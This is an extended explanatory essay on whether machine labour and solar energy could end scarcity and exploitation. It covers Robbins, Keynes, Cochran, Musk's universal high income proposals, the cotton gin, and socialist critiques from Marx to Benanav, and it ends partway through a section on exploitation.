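# Post-scarcity economics: would machine labour and solar energy end scarcity and the exploitation of the poor?

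## The claim and the economic terms it depends on

Post-scarcity economics is a loose set of arguments about what would happen to prices, work and social class if people could meet their needs with almost no labour. Most of its writers expect machine labour, meaning work that software and robots do in place of people, to make this possible, and many expect sunlight to power the machines. Some also argue that such an economy would end exploitation, which means taking unfair advantage of another person's weaker position for gain.

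Gregory Cochran (2007), in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a short essay for the website Edge, gave a compact version. Cochran, an optics consultant and anthropologist, wrote that most people have always been slaves of necessity, and that the few who were not lived by exploiting the rest. He expected engineers to build, within a generation, a machine that runs on solar cells, eats rock and makes copies of itself, and he thought such machines could end world poverty. Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

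1. Goods are scarce because work and energy are scarce.
2. Machines can supply the work, and sunlight can supply the energy.
3. So goods become nearly free.
4. The rich exploit the poor because they need the poor's work.
5. So exploitation ends.

Cochran does not number his steps, and he leaves the fourth mostly implicit, but listing them shows where the argument could fail. Cheap work and cheap energy make goods nearly free only if nothing else limits their supply and sellers pass on the savings. Removing the need for other people's work ends exploitation only if that need was its sole cause. A reader could also accept the claims about goods but reject those about exploitation, since an economy in which one family owned every machine could still produce goods very cheaply.

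### Scarcity, poverty and shortage

Economists usually explain scarcity by starting from the British economist Lionel Robbins's definition of economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) wrote that the subject is about how people act when they have various ends and only "scarce means which have alternative uses" to reach them with. Howson (2020), in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, describes this as still the most widely used definition of economics. "Scarce" in this sense does not simply mean rare, as it does in ordinary speech.

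Scarcity in the economist's sense exists when people want more than one thing, lack the time or the means to get all of it, and can put what they have to more than one use. Having more of one thing then means giving up some of another. Robbins tested the definition on odd cases. Manna from heaven may have been in short supply, but if nobody could trade it or save it for later, nobody had a decision to make. Air is a "free" good because nobody has to give up anything when a cubic foot of it is used.

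Scarcity therefore cannot be measured by counting objects. Good eggs are scarce because people want more of them than there are, while bad eggs are rarer but not scarce, because nobody wants them. Robbins gives the example of the British munitions industry on 11 November 1918. Its guns and lathes were wealth at five to eleven in the morning, but ten minutes later the armistice had made them a burden. He added in a footnote that if paid-for goods multiplied until they became free, wealth, counted as a flow of scarce goods, would shrink. Growing abundance could therefore appear in the national accounts as a decline.

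Taken literally, the first step of the abundance argument is false, because work and energy are only two of several scarce means. Time is another. Robbins imagined someone who wants to be both a philosopher and a mathematician but cannot learn fast enough to become both in one lifetime. He granted that creatures with modest enough wants might find every good free, but people want more than that and have only twenty-four hours in a day. It is true, more narrowly, that most manufactured goods are scarce mainly because making them takes work and energy. Individual goods can stop being scarce even if others always remain so.

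Robbins also distinguished technical problems from economic ones, and thought that the failure of scientifically trained people to see the difference was one of the main dangers to civilisation. If Robinson Crusoe has a limited pile of wood and wants it only for a fire, his problem is technical, and he needs to know about fires. Once he also wants a fence, he has an economic problem, because he has to decide how much wood to use for each, and knowing how to make fires and fences will not settle that. A machine that copies itself solves a technical problem, but someone still has to decide what the copies should make, and for whom.

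Scarcity is also different from poverty. Even a billionaire faces scarcity, because he can't attend two events at the same time. Poverty means having too little to live decently. It depends on both how much there is and who holds it, so people can go hungry in a country with full granaries. A shortage is narrower than scarcity, and exists when buyers want more of something at the going price than sellers offer. A higher price will end the shortage but not the scarcity, and it may deepen poverty because the people who stop buying are the ones who cannot pay.

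### What "post-scarcity" means

Writers use "post-scarcity" for at least three conditions. In the most extreme, everything is free. Robbins's point about time is enough to rule that out, and few people who have thought hard about the subject defend it. In a much weaker one, everyone has what they need, however much work that takes, so a prosperous country with long working hours and a generous welfare state could qualify.

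Most serious writers use "post-scarcity" to mean something in between: everyone can meet their basic needs, and many of their wants, with almost no work. They usually add that some things will stay scarce. This meaning suits the argument about machines because it requires an end to toil but not to the need to choose between scarce things. It also makes the claim testable, since one can measure how many hours an ordinary person must work to have a decent life and whether that number is falling.

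### A village with one bakery and one lakeshore

The remaining terms are easier to learn from a numerical example. A village of a hundred households, most of them farmers, has one bakery and one strip of lakeside land with room for ten houses. Each household buys two loaves a day at 3 coins a loaf, so the bakery takes in 600 coins a day. It pays 200 coins for flour and fuel and 280 in wages to four bakers, which leaves 120 for the woman who owns the ovens.

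Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit. If a bakery needs 1 coin of flour and fuel and 1.40 coins of a baker's time to make one more loaf, the loaf's marginal cost is 2.40 coins. Suppose the bakery has 400 coins of income left after paying its suppliers. The labour share is the part paid in wages, here 70%. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of machines, land and companies, here the bakery owner's 30%.

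Now the owner installs robots and solar panels, and machines on the farms make flour cheap too, so the marginal cost of a loaf falls to 0.10 coins. She can keep charging 3 coins because the village wants bread and she has the only bakery. If she does, she takes in 600 coins, pays 20 to her suppliers and keeps 580, out of which she pays for the robots. The labour share of the bakery's income is zero.

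Suppose instead that a neighbour can also buy robots and opens a second bakery, and competition pushes the price down to 0.20. A household's daily bread now costs 0.40, down from 6 coins. A farming family gains 5.60 a day. Each baker's household gains the same amount but loses a wage of 70. So cheap machines lead to nearly free goods only if there is competition, or some public rule that has the same effect. Even then, cheap goods do not replace a lost income unless nearly everything the family buys becomes cheap.

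At the new price a household could buy thirty loaves for what two used to cost, but it would still eat about two. It has reached satiation, the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing to a person's welfare. Without satiation, post-scarcity would be unattainable, because no output would ever be enough.

The lakeshore is different because far more than ten households would like to live there, and robots can't make more of it. If the keenest household without a plot could pay 4 coins a day, rents settle at about 4 coins, because a landlord who asked for less could get a better offer. The landowner's 40 coins a day are a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply nobody can expand to meet demand. Cheap bread then leaves each farming family with another 5.60 coins a day, so the family without a plot can offer as much as 9.60. Rents rise, and part of what the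 machines saved goes to the landowner, who did nothing to make bread cheaper.

Before the robots came, the bakers could stop work and leave the village without bread. This gave them bargaining power, the ability to obtain a share because others would lose something if they withheld work, taxes, votes or consent. They still have their votes, but they can no longer threaten to stop work. Under full automation, where machines can do every task in a supply chain, including making more machines, every other worker in the village would be in the same position. The owner no longer gains anything from the bakers, so by the reasoning of steps 4 and 5 she has stopped exploiting them, but they are also out of work. Much of the dispute is about whether this counts as liberation.

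### Aristotle's looms and Keynes's fifteen hours

Cochran credits Aristotle with the view that slavery would end only when looms weave by themselves, but this is a stronger claim than Aristotle made. In Book I of *Politics*, Aristotle was explaining why a household needs slaves. He called a tool a lifeless instrument and a slave a living one, and wrote that if the shuttle could weave and the plectrum play the lyre with no hand to guide them, "chief workmen would not want servants, nor masters slaves". He meant this as a hypothetical and did not offer it as a hope. In the next chapter, he argues that some people are slaves by nature and better off with a master.

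Two details of the passage matter for the modern argument. Right after mentioning the looms, Aristotle distinguishes the shuttle, which is for producing things, from the slave, who is for helping his master live. A loom that worked by itself would therefore replace the weaver but not the valet. Also, in the sentence about the looms, Aristotle considers only what masters would want, and does not ask what would happen to slaves whom no master wanted.

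The best-known modern forecast is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, by the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930). Writing during the slump, he asked readers to look beyond it and think about compound growth. He calculated that capital growing by 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also rising by more than 1% a year. He concluded that by about 2030 the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high as in 1930.

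Keynes then argued that growth could satisfy people's absolute needs, which they feel whatever their neighbours have. He thought relative needs, which come from the wish to be above one's neighbours, might have no limit. Economists now call the goods that serve this wish positional. Once absolute needs were satisfied, the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so. People would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mainly because they would be unhappy with no work at all. Keynes knew that machines might displace workers faster than the economy found new uses for them. He called this "technological unemployment", a term he expected some of his readers not to know yet, and thought it was a passing phase.

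Keynes was right about income, even though he had assumed no important wars or population growth and the world had both. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, finds that British output per person in 2011 was already 5.15 times its 1931 level. For the United States, Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* gives a multiple of 7.9 by 2030 even if growth slows to 1% a year. *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock*, from the think tank Avenir Suisse, puts real income per person in Switzerland at about six times its 1930 level.

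Keynes was wrong about hours. His fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, by Crafts's figures. The latest OECD figures, reprinted by the Japanese labour institute JILPT in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), cover both sexes and include part-timers. In 2024 the average worker put in 1,796 hours in the United States, 1,512 in Britain and 1,331 in Germany. JILPT warns against comparing levels between countries because the methods differ, but none of these is close to 780. The American figure was 1,882 in 1985, so it has fallen by less than 5% in about four decades. In November 2026 the average private-sector working week in the United States was 34.4 hours, according to official figures in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026).

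Crafts partly defends Keynes's forecast. A twenty-year-old man could expect fewer than five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Over a lifetime, time free from paid work rose by 58%, slightly more than the 53% that Crafts thinks a lifetime version of the forecast would have implied. But about seven-tenths of the gain comes after retirement, and some of it goes on housework. Leisure itself rose by 42%, where Keynes would probably have expected 56%. Retirement also helps to explain the long working weeks, since people have to save for it while they work. Economists' other explanations are that higher wages increase the pay lost by taking an hour off, that new goods create new wants, and that people spend to keep up with each other.

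Employers also have a say in how the time saved by machines is used. Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026) quotes Tim Walsh, head of the accounting firm KPMG in the United States, who agrees that AI brings real gains in efficiency and plans to use them to handle more business with more staff. Keynes wrote as if "we" would decide together how to spend that time. He listed four things that would set the pace of progress (control of population, the avoidance of war, trust in science and the rate of saving), but did not include who would own the machines.

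### Where the three positions part

Writers who share Cochran's view hold that poverty and exploitation both come from the scarcity of labour and energy, and that enough machines will end both. Socialists reply that the bakers were exploited because someone else owned the ovens, so exploitation would continue if the same people owned the robots and would end only when ownership changed. A third group worries less about exploitation than about what may follow it, when people whose work nobody needs lose the power to claim a share of anything, however much there is. Evidence can inform much of this disagreement. How much energy could sunlight supply for each person, and how fast could machines build more machines? What would stay scarce, as the lakeshore did, once bread and refrigerators cost almost nothing? Who would receive the income that now goes to wages? What would happen to poor countries,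 many of which own few machines and earn their living by selling cheap labour to richer ones?

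## The case that machines and sunlight would end poverty and exploitation

Cochran wrote *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* in January 2007, when Edge asked scientists and other thinkers what they were optimistic about. He opened with God's words to Adam in Genesis, "In the sweat of thy face shalt thou eat bread", and said this had always been true. Machines had eased the burden in rich countries, he wrote, but most of humanity still carried it. He said pessimists were wrong to doubt that the world had enough fuel, or a stable enough climate, for everyone to live as Americans do.

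He based his confidence on the self-copying machine, an idea he credited to the mathematician John von Neumann. If each machine took six months to copy itself, he thought trillions could be at work a generation after the first. The arithmetic is right, because one machine that doubles twice a year becomes a trillion after forty doublings, or twenty years. Since the machines would make their own mechanical and electronic parts, they could also make toasters, refrigerators and Lamborghinis, and the electricity to run them. Nearly two decades later, nobody has built the first machine, though the generation he allowed for has not yet ended.

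Most of the essay supports the first three of the five steps, which concern goods and end in "two cars in every pot". Its only support for the two steps about exploitation is the sentence about slaves of necessity and the remark, about Aristotle's looms, that "we're almost there".

Cochran also wrote that the machines would be "programmed and controlled by us" and would work for humanity, but did not say who "us" meant. He raised ownership only in a joke, noting that solar cells to power the whole world would fit inside Saudi Arabia's Empty Quarter and that "we like depending on the Saudis for energy". A blogger at the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, replied at the time that Cochran had slightly missed something: such machines could make unlimited weapons as easily as unlimited products. That matters for the fifth step, because an owner with unlimited weapons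 could take what he liked from people whose work he did not need.

A defender can still make a better argument for the last two steps than Cochran did. Suppose a landowner keeps a labourer in bondage. Food, shelter and guards cost 4 coins a day and the labourer's work brings in 10, so the landowner gains 6. Then rival estates buy machines that do the same work for 1 coin, and competition lowers the value of a day's work to 1. The landowner now loses 3 coins a day by holding the labourer, so he lets him go, even if he is no kinder than before. On this view, machines remove the strong incentive that laws and sermons against slavery have to work against.

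The same calculation applies to free workers in the district, whose day's work is also worth only 1 coin. If a day's food and housing still cost 3 coins, they cannot live on their wages. So the machines that free labourers must also make food and housing cost almost nothing, or someone must give the labourers an income.

### Elon Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, proposes to give everyone an income. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI and robotics were the only way to solve global poverty (Fortune, 2026). On 17 April, in a post about people who lose their jobs on X, the social network he owns, he called for a "universal high income" that the federal government would pay by cheque (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks*, 2026). The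 phrase is a play on universal basic income, a regular payment that gives everyone a financial floor (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026), but Musk has a much more generous income in mind.

On 11 June the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis posted a clip from a March conversation in which Elon Musk said that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". The next day SpaceX's stock market listing made Musk the world's first trillionaire, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*. In the full conversation, Moonshots with Peter Diamandis' *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk predicted an economy ten times its present size within ten years and put the chance of a great future at about 80%. He expected machines to make so much that they would "run out of things to do for the humans". When Diamandis asked how society would reach universal high income,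 Musk answered that "we're basically just issuing money to people".

The other June statement, according to the Indian magazine Business Today, was a post on X in which Musk wrote that conventional money would lose its relevance long before a millionth of the Sun's power was harnessed for AI. "Mass and energy will take the place of dollars", he wrote. Finviz's *In Musk We Trust?* (2026) records that he had posted much the same claim on 13 February. He told Diamandis that he expects AI systems to stop using human currency and to care only about "wattage and tonnage", which helps to explain the claim. This leaves open whether people would still need money, but if machines trade in mass and energy, then both are still scarce, and someone has to own them or control who uses them.

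Musk gave his fullest account in July, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026). He said that "Money won't matter in 2036", and the magazine's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, pressed him on how people without jobs would live until then. He said the Treasury should send them cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation, and he replied that prices fall if output grows faster than the money supply, so the problem will be deflation. He guessed that he would pay "many trillions in tax" and said he was fine with that, but added that tax would become "somewhat irrelevant" too. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* sums this up as a suggestion that large-scale redistribution may be necessary, but he was less definite in the interview. Asked about giving ordinary Americans shares in his companies, he said that SpaceX's listing had let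 the public own a piece of it, though a listing helps only people who have money to invest.

On 29 September, beside President Trump outside the West Wing of the White House, Musk said that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world "better medical care than anyone here, including me". A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026) records Musk's reply that jobs have always changed. He gave the example of the human "computers" who once filled buildings working out bank interest by hand, a job that nobody wants back.

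The example fits badly with Musk's own forecast. When electronic machines took over calculation, clerks could move to work that machines could not do. Musk told The Economist that AI will be able to do any job better than any person, which would leave displaced workers no such work to move to. His answer for people with no job is the cheques, but he did not mention them to the reporter.

### Could the Treasury simply print the income?

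Musk's point about inflation is correct, though limited. Suppose an economy makes 100 baskets of goods a month and people spend 100 coins on them, so a basket costs 1 coin. Robots then raise output to 1,000 baskets, and their owners end up with all 100 coins. If the Treasury prints another 100 coins and gives them to everyone else, people spend 200 coins on 1,000 baskets and a basket costs 0.20 coins. The people without robots can buy 500 baskets, half of the total. If the Treasury prints only 10 coins, a basket costs 0.11 coins and they can buy about 91.

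Prices fall steeply either way, so a lack of inflation doesn't show whether the cheques are generous. Although nobody receives a tax bill, the cheques reduce what the owners can buy, from all 1,000 baskets without them to only 500 with the larger payment.

The Treasury also cannot keep this up for long. Once people have spent their coins, the owners hold all 200. To give everyone else half the output again next month, the Treasury must print 200 more, and prices will double unless output does too. Printing can therefore fund a universal income only while output is growing very fast. Musk himself expects machines to run out of things to do for people eventually. After that, a government that wanted to keep up the payments without inflation would have to tax the coins back from the owners.

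So even with abundance, the size of the payment would be a political decision, and Musk has said little about it. Barrington (2026), in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington*, points out that his July remarks included no amount, eligibility rules, source of funds or timetable. Musk promises to end global poverty and improve medical care for everyone on Earth, but the only payment he has described would come from the US Treasury, which has no evident reason to pay people in other countries, such as Malawi.

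Other believers in abundance are more careful on this point. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla responded to the July interview by saying that money would cease to matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, treats this condition as a warning. The economist Ioana Marinescu, whom Rogelberg quotes, worries that the people who gain from AI will then ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

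### What earlier machines did

Defenders of the view can also point out that, over two centuries, engines took over much of the exhausting work of hauling, pumping and threshing, while most countries outlawed slavery and sent their children to school. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, base their case for full automation on this record. They run Mechanize, which sells AI developers the means to train systems to do people's jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. It is franker than most writing on this side, because it begins by conceding that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to survive.

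Barnett and colleagues' main precedent is the decline of child labour. Farm families once put children to work from about the age of five because they could not afford to let them play. Reapers, steel ploughs and combine harvesters then let each worker produce more food, while power looms and assembly lines made clothes and transport cheap. Parents who no longer depended on their children's earnings stopped sending them to work. In this account, people came to see childhood as a time for school and play only after these changes, and governments then outlawed most child labour. Barnett and colleagues expect adults to follow the same path, and think the law may eventually treat human labour as superfluous or even inhumane. They accept that politics helped free children, but they think economic forces made the change possible.

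This is probably right about the long run, but the first large factories made child labour worse. When British mill owners mechanised spinning in the late eighteenth century, they hired large numbers of children, because working the new machines took nimble fingers more than strength. In 1833 Parliament passed the Factory Act, which barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. Ending the problem took wealth as well as legislation. Later growth made such laws much easier to enforce, since a family that can eat without a child's wage has less reason to hide the child from the inspector.

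The link between machinery and the end of servitude is weaker still. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, when its peasants still reaped by hand. Britain legislated in 1833 to end slavery in most of its empire, although sugar planters still needed people to cut cane and soon brought in indentured workers from India to do it. If servitude could end only when masters no longer needed forced labour, neither reform should have happened when it did. A defender could make the more modest and more believable claim that coerced work shrank for good only in countries that went on to industrialise.

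Barnett and colleagues also compare the future with Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, and only citizens qualify for most state benefits, including a minimum pension of more than $5,700 a month and retirement at 50. They suggest that if trillions of robots and digital workers took the migrants' place, all of humanity could live as Qatari citizens do. They estimate that if output rose tenfold and tax revenue kept pace, the United States could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. The comparison shows that a class of people can live well on work that others do. It also shows that their comfort depends on citizenship, because Qataris receive the money, much of it from natural gas, as citizens of the state that controls the gas. The migrants work hard and qualify for almost none of it. If robots took over their jobs, the migrants would go home with no wages and no claim on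 what the robots produce.

### The cotton gin

American slavery is the hardest case for the view that machines free people. Short-staple cotton, which grew well across the inland South, has sticky seeds, and by the usual estimate one person needed a day to clean a single pound by hand. The gin that Eli Whitney patented in 1794 let one person clean about fifty. It did away with one of the most tedious jobs on the plantation, yet the number of enslaved people counted in the federal census grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Over the same years the cotton crop rose from a few thousand bales to around 4 million, and slaveholders and traders moved roughly a million enslaved people from the older states to the new cotton lands.

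The gin was only one cause. British mills wanted ever more cotton, and the United States was seizing new land from Native Americans to grow it on. But the gin removed the bottleneck in cleaning, and a rough calculation shows how saving labour can increase the demand for it. The calculation leaves out planting and hoeing, and assumes that picking enough cotton for a pound of clean fibre takes a tenth of a day. Before the gin, each pound took 1.1 days, nearly all of it cleaning. With the gin it took 0.12 days, about a ninth as much. Planters would have needed fewer workers if the crop had grown less than ninefold, but it grew about a thousandfold, so they needed far more. Cotton was still picked by hand, and the gin made each enslaved worker far more valuable to the enslaver.

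Defenders reply that the cotton gin automated one step and left the others to people. Economists call such steps complements because making one cheaper makes the others more valuable. Full automation would leave no steps for people, so cheaper machines couldn't raise the value of anyone's forced work. The later history of cotton partly supports this. Picking machines spread across the South after the Second World War, and by the end of the 1960s they harvested nearly all the American crop. The sharecropping system, which had kept many Black families poor and in debt to landowners, collapsed as the need for pickers fell.

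The reply holds once automation is complete, but it has two weaknesses. American slavery ended in 1865 through war and a constitutional amendment, some eighty years before machines could pick the cotton, so people enslaved then would have died before technology freed them. The reply also leaves out the years before full automation, when machines will still do some jobs badly. Cheap machines could make the people who do those jobs more valuable. That should raise pay for workers who are free to bargain or leave, but it gives whoever controls unfree workers a stronger reason to keep hold of them, as it did in the South.

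### The two premises that carry the weight

The case depends most on its fourth step, that the rich exploit the poor because they need the poor's work. The reasoning is good where the rich want that work, since few people would pay to guard a labourer who costs more than a machine. But powerful people have also wanted other things from weaker ones, including land, obedience and the satisfaction of having servants. The bakery owner in the village example no longer needed her bakers once she had robots, but as the only seller she could keep her price high. She gains from her customers' hunger and the lack of a rival, and better robots would change neither, so this kind of exploitation can continue after the victim's work has lost its value.

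The third step matters as much, because goods that cost almost nothing to make do little for people who cannot obtain them. Mobile phones spread through most of the poor world within a few decades, as makers and networks competed to sell them cheaply. Medical care, Musk's own example, is plentiful in the United States by any historical standard, but what a patient gets still depends heavily on insurance, which for many Americans comes with a job. According to the figures Stanciuc collects, the country spent $14,775 per person on health in 2024, almost twice the average of comparable rich countries, yet its people live about 3.7 years less, and some 26.7 million of them had no insurance at any point in 2025.

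Barnett and colleagues accept that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They consider the risk small, "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", which are home to less than a fifth of the world's population.

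## The socialist case: exploitation ends only when ownership changes

Socialists start with the people who would own almost nothing when full automation arrived. Most agree with Cochran that abundance would help, and some think an equal society is impossible without it. But they hold that whoever owns the machines decides who benefits, so ownership must change.

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2004), in *Foundations of a Neo-Marxist Class Analysis*, reduced the modern version to three claims. People would flourish more if they shared the material conditions of life equally. A highly productive economy makes that feasible. Capitalism builds such an economy but also creates institutions and power relations that stop people from sharing the results. One of Wright's models is the public library, where readers borrow the books they need regardless of what they can afford. This requires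 enough books, which is why abundance matters to the theory. Marxists disagree about how much it matters and whether the change requires revolution or can come through gradual reform.

A socialist can therefore accept everything Cochran wrote about cheap goods but dispute his fourth step, that the rich exploit the poor because they need the poor's work. Socialists reply that this need explains only why the rich offer them work. They argue that the poor accept it because other people own everything they would need to support themselves, and that better machines don't change that.

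### Marx on machines

Karl Marx worked on the problem in notebooks from 1857 and 1858, published long after his death as the *Grundrisse*. A passage known as *The Fragment on Machines* describes a factory where the machine has the skill the craftsman once had, and the worker has become a "watchman and regulator" beside it. As industry draws more on science, Marx argued, wealth comes to depend less on hours of work and more on collective knowledge, which he called the general intellect. Yet employers still make their profit from hours of work. Marx called capital a "moving contradiction" because it keeps cutting the labour each good requires while treating labour time as the only source of wealth.

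Marx did not expect machines to shorten the working day by themselves. He wrote that an employer uses a machine only to the extent that it lets the worker spend more of the day working for the employer. Suppose a worker needs six hours of a twelve-hour day to produce the value of his keep. A machine that cuts this to three hours could give him a nine-hour day. If the employer keeps the day at twelve hours, the time spent working for the employer, which Marx called surplus labour, rises from six hours to nine. Marx thought workers would gain the time saved only once they had taken over their own surplus labour, and that they would then measure wealth in free time.

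The passage also contains the main socialist claim in its simplest form. Marx argued that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital, just as gold would still be useful if people stopped using it as money. A society can therefore change who owns a loom without changing what the loom can do.

In the Fragment, Marx predicted that direct labour would shrink to a subordinate part of production, but he still called it "indispensable". Some modern readers therefore go too far when they treat the passage as a prophecy of full automation. Spence, in *Marx against Marx* (2019), argues that it is mainly about fixed capital, meaning machines and other lasting equipment, and that it does not fit with the rest of Marx's thought.

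Marx returned to ownership in 1875, when German socialists drafted a programme that began by calling labour the source of all wealth. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, he objected that nature is also a source of wealth, and that people can work on it only if its owners let them. He wrote that a man who owns nothing except his capacity to work "can only work with their permission, hence live only with their permission." Under full automation, the owners would have no reason to let him work, but he would still need their permission to live.

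Marx also thought it a mistake for socialists to make a fuss about distribution. In his view, who owns the land and machinery determines who gets the consumer goods. A Marxist would therefore regard Musk's cheques as an attempt to fix distribution without changing the ownership that produces it.

Marx's own plan for distribution had two phases. In the first, society would set aside part of its output to replace and expand equipment, insure against accidents, pay for administration, schools and health care, and support people who could not work. Each worker would then receive a certificate for hours worked and could exchange it for goods that had taken the same number of hours to make. Marx saw that this would favour strong workers and those without children. Society could give to each according to need only in a later phase, when wealth flowed "more abundantly".

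Full automation would make the first phase unworkable. If nobody works, nobody earns a certificate, and everyone has to live on the fund for people who cannot work. A fully automated socialist economy would have to start with the second phase, and its members would have to decide whose needs come first without a record of hours worked.

### Bookchin, Frase and Bastani

The American anarchist Murray Bookchin thought the second phase was already within reach. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), a collection of essays written mostly in the 1960s, he argued that automation and new sources of energy, including the sun, had made abundance for all possible. Marxist parties had justified a strong state as a way to build up industry while goods were scarce, and Bookchin replied that this justification no longer applied. He wanted small communities to govern themselves and run small, versatile machines.

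He was too early about abundance. World output per person in the early 1970s was only about a quarter of the American level, so sharing it equally would have given everyone a modest life. His warning about the state has held up better. If officials control every robot, citizens who own the robots on paper may be as dependent as any employee. The Soviet Union abolished private ownership of factories without giving ordinary workers much say in running them, and Wright allows that this kind of state ownership might form its own class system.

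A society can therefore have abundance without equality, or the reverse. In *Four Futures* (2011), the American writer Peter Frase assumes that machines do all the work, then describes four possible societies, depending on whether energy and materials are plentiful and whether people are equal.

| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Abundance** | Communism: people take what they want and work only on what they enjoy | Rentism: goods cost almost nothing to make, but owners charge for permission to make them |
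| **Scarcity** | Socialism: everyone gets an allowance of energy and materials | Exterminism: an elite lives in comfort, walls out people it does not need and may finally kill them |

Cochran's argument overlooks rentism. Frase imagines that every household has access to a machine that can make anything, like the replicator in *Star Trek*. Earl Grey tea is still scarce, but only because the law lets a company own the rights to its pattern, so anyone who wants a cup must pay a licence fee or break the law.

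Licence owners in such a society would have trouble finding customers. Designers, marketers, lawyers and guards might still earn wages, although machines could take over much of their work too. Everyone else would need another source of money to pay the licence fees. Licence owners as a group would gain from paying a tax that gave their customers money to spend, but each would prefer the others to pay it. Frase also asks why people who could replicate anything would charge for it. He suggests that they might need one another's licences, or might enjoy having power over others.

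His two questions are less independent than they appear in the table. An elite loses less by sharing when there is plenty to go round, and Frase notes that the rich could buy off the poor if resources were not too tight. Abundance should therefore make equality somewhat more likely, but not certain.

The British writer Aaron Bastani comes closest to combining Cochran's technology with Marx's politics. In *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019), he expects solar power, robots, gene editing, laboratory-grown meat and minerals from asteroids to push the cost of many goods towards zero. He argues that firms could then profit only by restricting supply, so capitalism would obstruct the abundance it had made possible. In *Envisioning the Future of Work*, Spencer (2026) finds that the wider group of "post-work" writers who call for full automation regard work under capitalism as invariably meaningless.

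Bastani's programme is milder than his title suggests. It includes free public services such as housing, transport and health care, as well as worker-owned firms and public banks. Several countries have provided health care free at the point of use for decades without advanced automation or asteroid mining, so the rest of the programme may not need to wait for them either.

### Benanav's dissent

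The economic historian Aaron Benanav thinks it should not wait. In the second part of an essay for New Left Review in 2019, he agreed with writers on automation that demand for labour is weak, but he blamed the slowdown in economic growth since the 1970s rather than automation. He traced that slowdown to countries building more industrial capacity than world markets could absorb.

People may blame automation for job losses caused by slow growth, because they still see machines in factories where workers used to stand. The number of jobs grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of output per worker. If output grows by 5% a year and output per worker by 4%, jobs grow by 1%. If those rates fall to 1% and 2%, jobs shrink by 1%, although productivity is improving only half as fast as before.

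Benanav accepts that technology can destroy jobs very quickly. In 1950 farming employed 24% of workers in West Germany, 25% in France, 42% in Japan and 47% in Italy. By 2010 the share was under 5% in all four. He attributes the decline to synthetic fertiliser, hybrid crops and farm machinery, and calls "nitrogen capitalism" the great job destroyer of the twentieth century. But fast growth elsewhere could absorb many of those workers, and he thinks the lack of such growth is the main problem now. He expected this to lead to more insecure and part-time work, not sudden mass unemployment.

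Benanav wrote before the current AI systems existed, and the evidence since then is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson has been tracking AI's effect on entry-level jobs in the United States. The effect had grown by roughly half a percentage point a month up to April 2026, and it remained when he excluded the technology industry. The news outlet The Insider found no meaningful rise in unemployment from AI in either the United States or Europe. Both findings can be true, because employers can hire fewer beginners without dismissing many people. Benanav's explanation therefore still fits the overall figures, but it describes the past half-century and gives little reason to expect the same of machines that could do nearly every job.

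His other argument doesn't depend on that forecast. Bastani and Frase imagine full automation and ask what freedom it would allow. In his book on automation, Benanav starts from a world where everyone has dignity, health care and education, and asks what technical changes that world would need. Much of his answer is to share out the work that remains. If a hundred adults have 2,000 hours of necessary work to do each week, twenty hours each will cover it, even if no more of that work is ever automated. Harney (2021), in *Post-Scarcity without a Fully-Automated World*, welcomed the book as an alternative to fantasies about automation.

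The difficulty is deciding who does the unpleasant jobs and which projects get the steel. In *Beyond capitalism*, Benanav (2026) proposes two digital currencies, credits for consumption and points for production, so that nobody could turn control of production into private wealth. Elected boards in each sector would direct investment towards aims such as cleaner energy, better care and shorter working hours. Markets would remain, and the change would come through a series of reforms. No country has tried this combination, so there is no evidence yet that elected boards would invest well.

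### Is the neighbour exploited?

All these writers assume that workers under capitalism are exploited, but theorists disagree about what that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) shows that most of the disagreement is about what makes an advantage unfair. An example of a small economy shows why this disagreement matters.

A woman owns a valley, with its farmland, its solar panels and ten robots that tend the crops. Her only neighbour owns nothing. The robots still need someone to guide them, so she hires him. He works twelve hours a day, and the farm yields twelve baskets of food after she has set aside enough to replace worn-out parts. She pays him four baskets, just enough to live on, and keeps eight without working.

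Marx would divide the neighbour's day in two. In the first four hours he produces the equivalent of his wage, and in the other eight he works for the owner for nothing. Marx called the unpaid part surplus labour and measured the rate of exploitation as S/V, the surplus divided by the wage, which here is 8/4, or 200%. A medieval serf who spent some days on his lord's field could see this division, but a wage hides it. Marx thought the work was forced as well as partly unpaid, since the neighbour's alternative was to starve.

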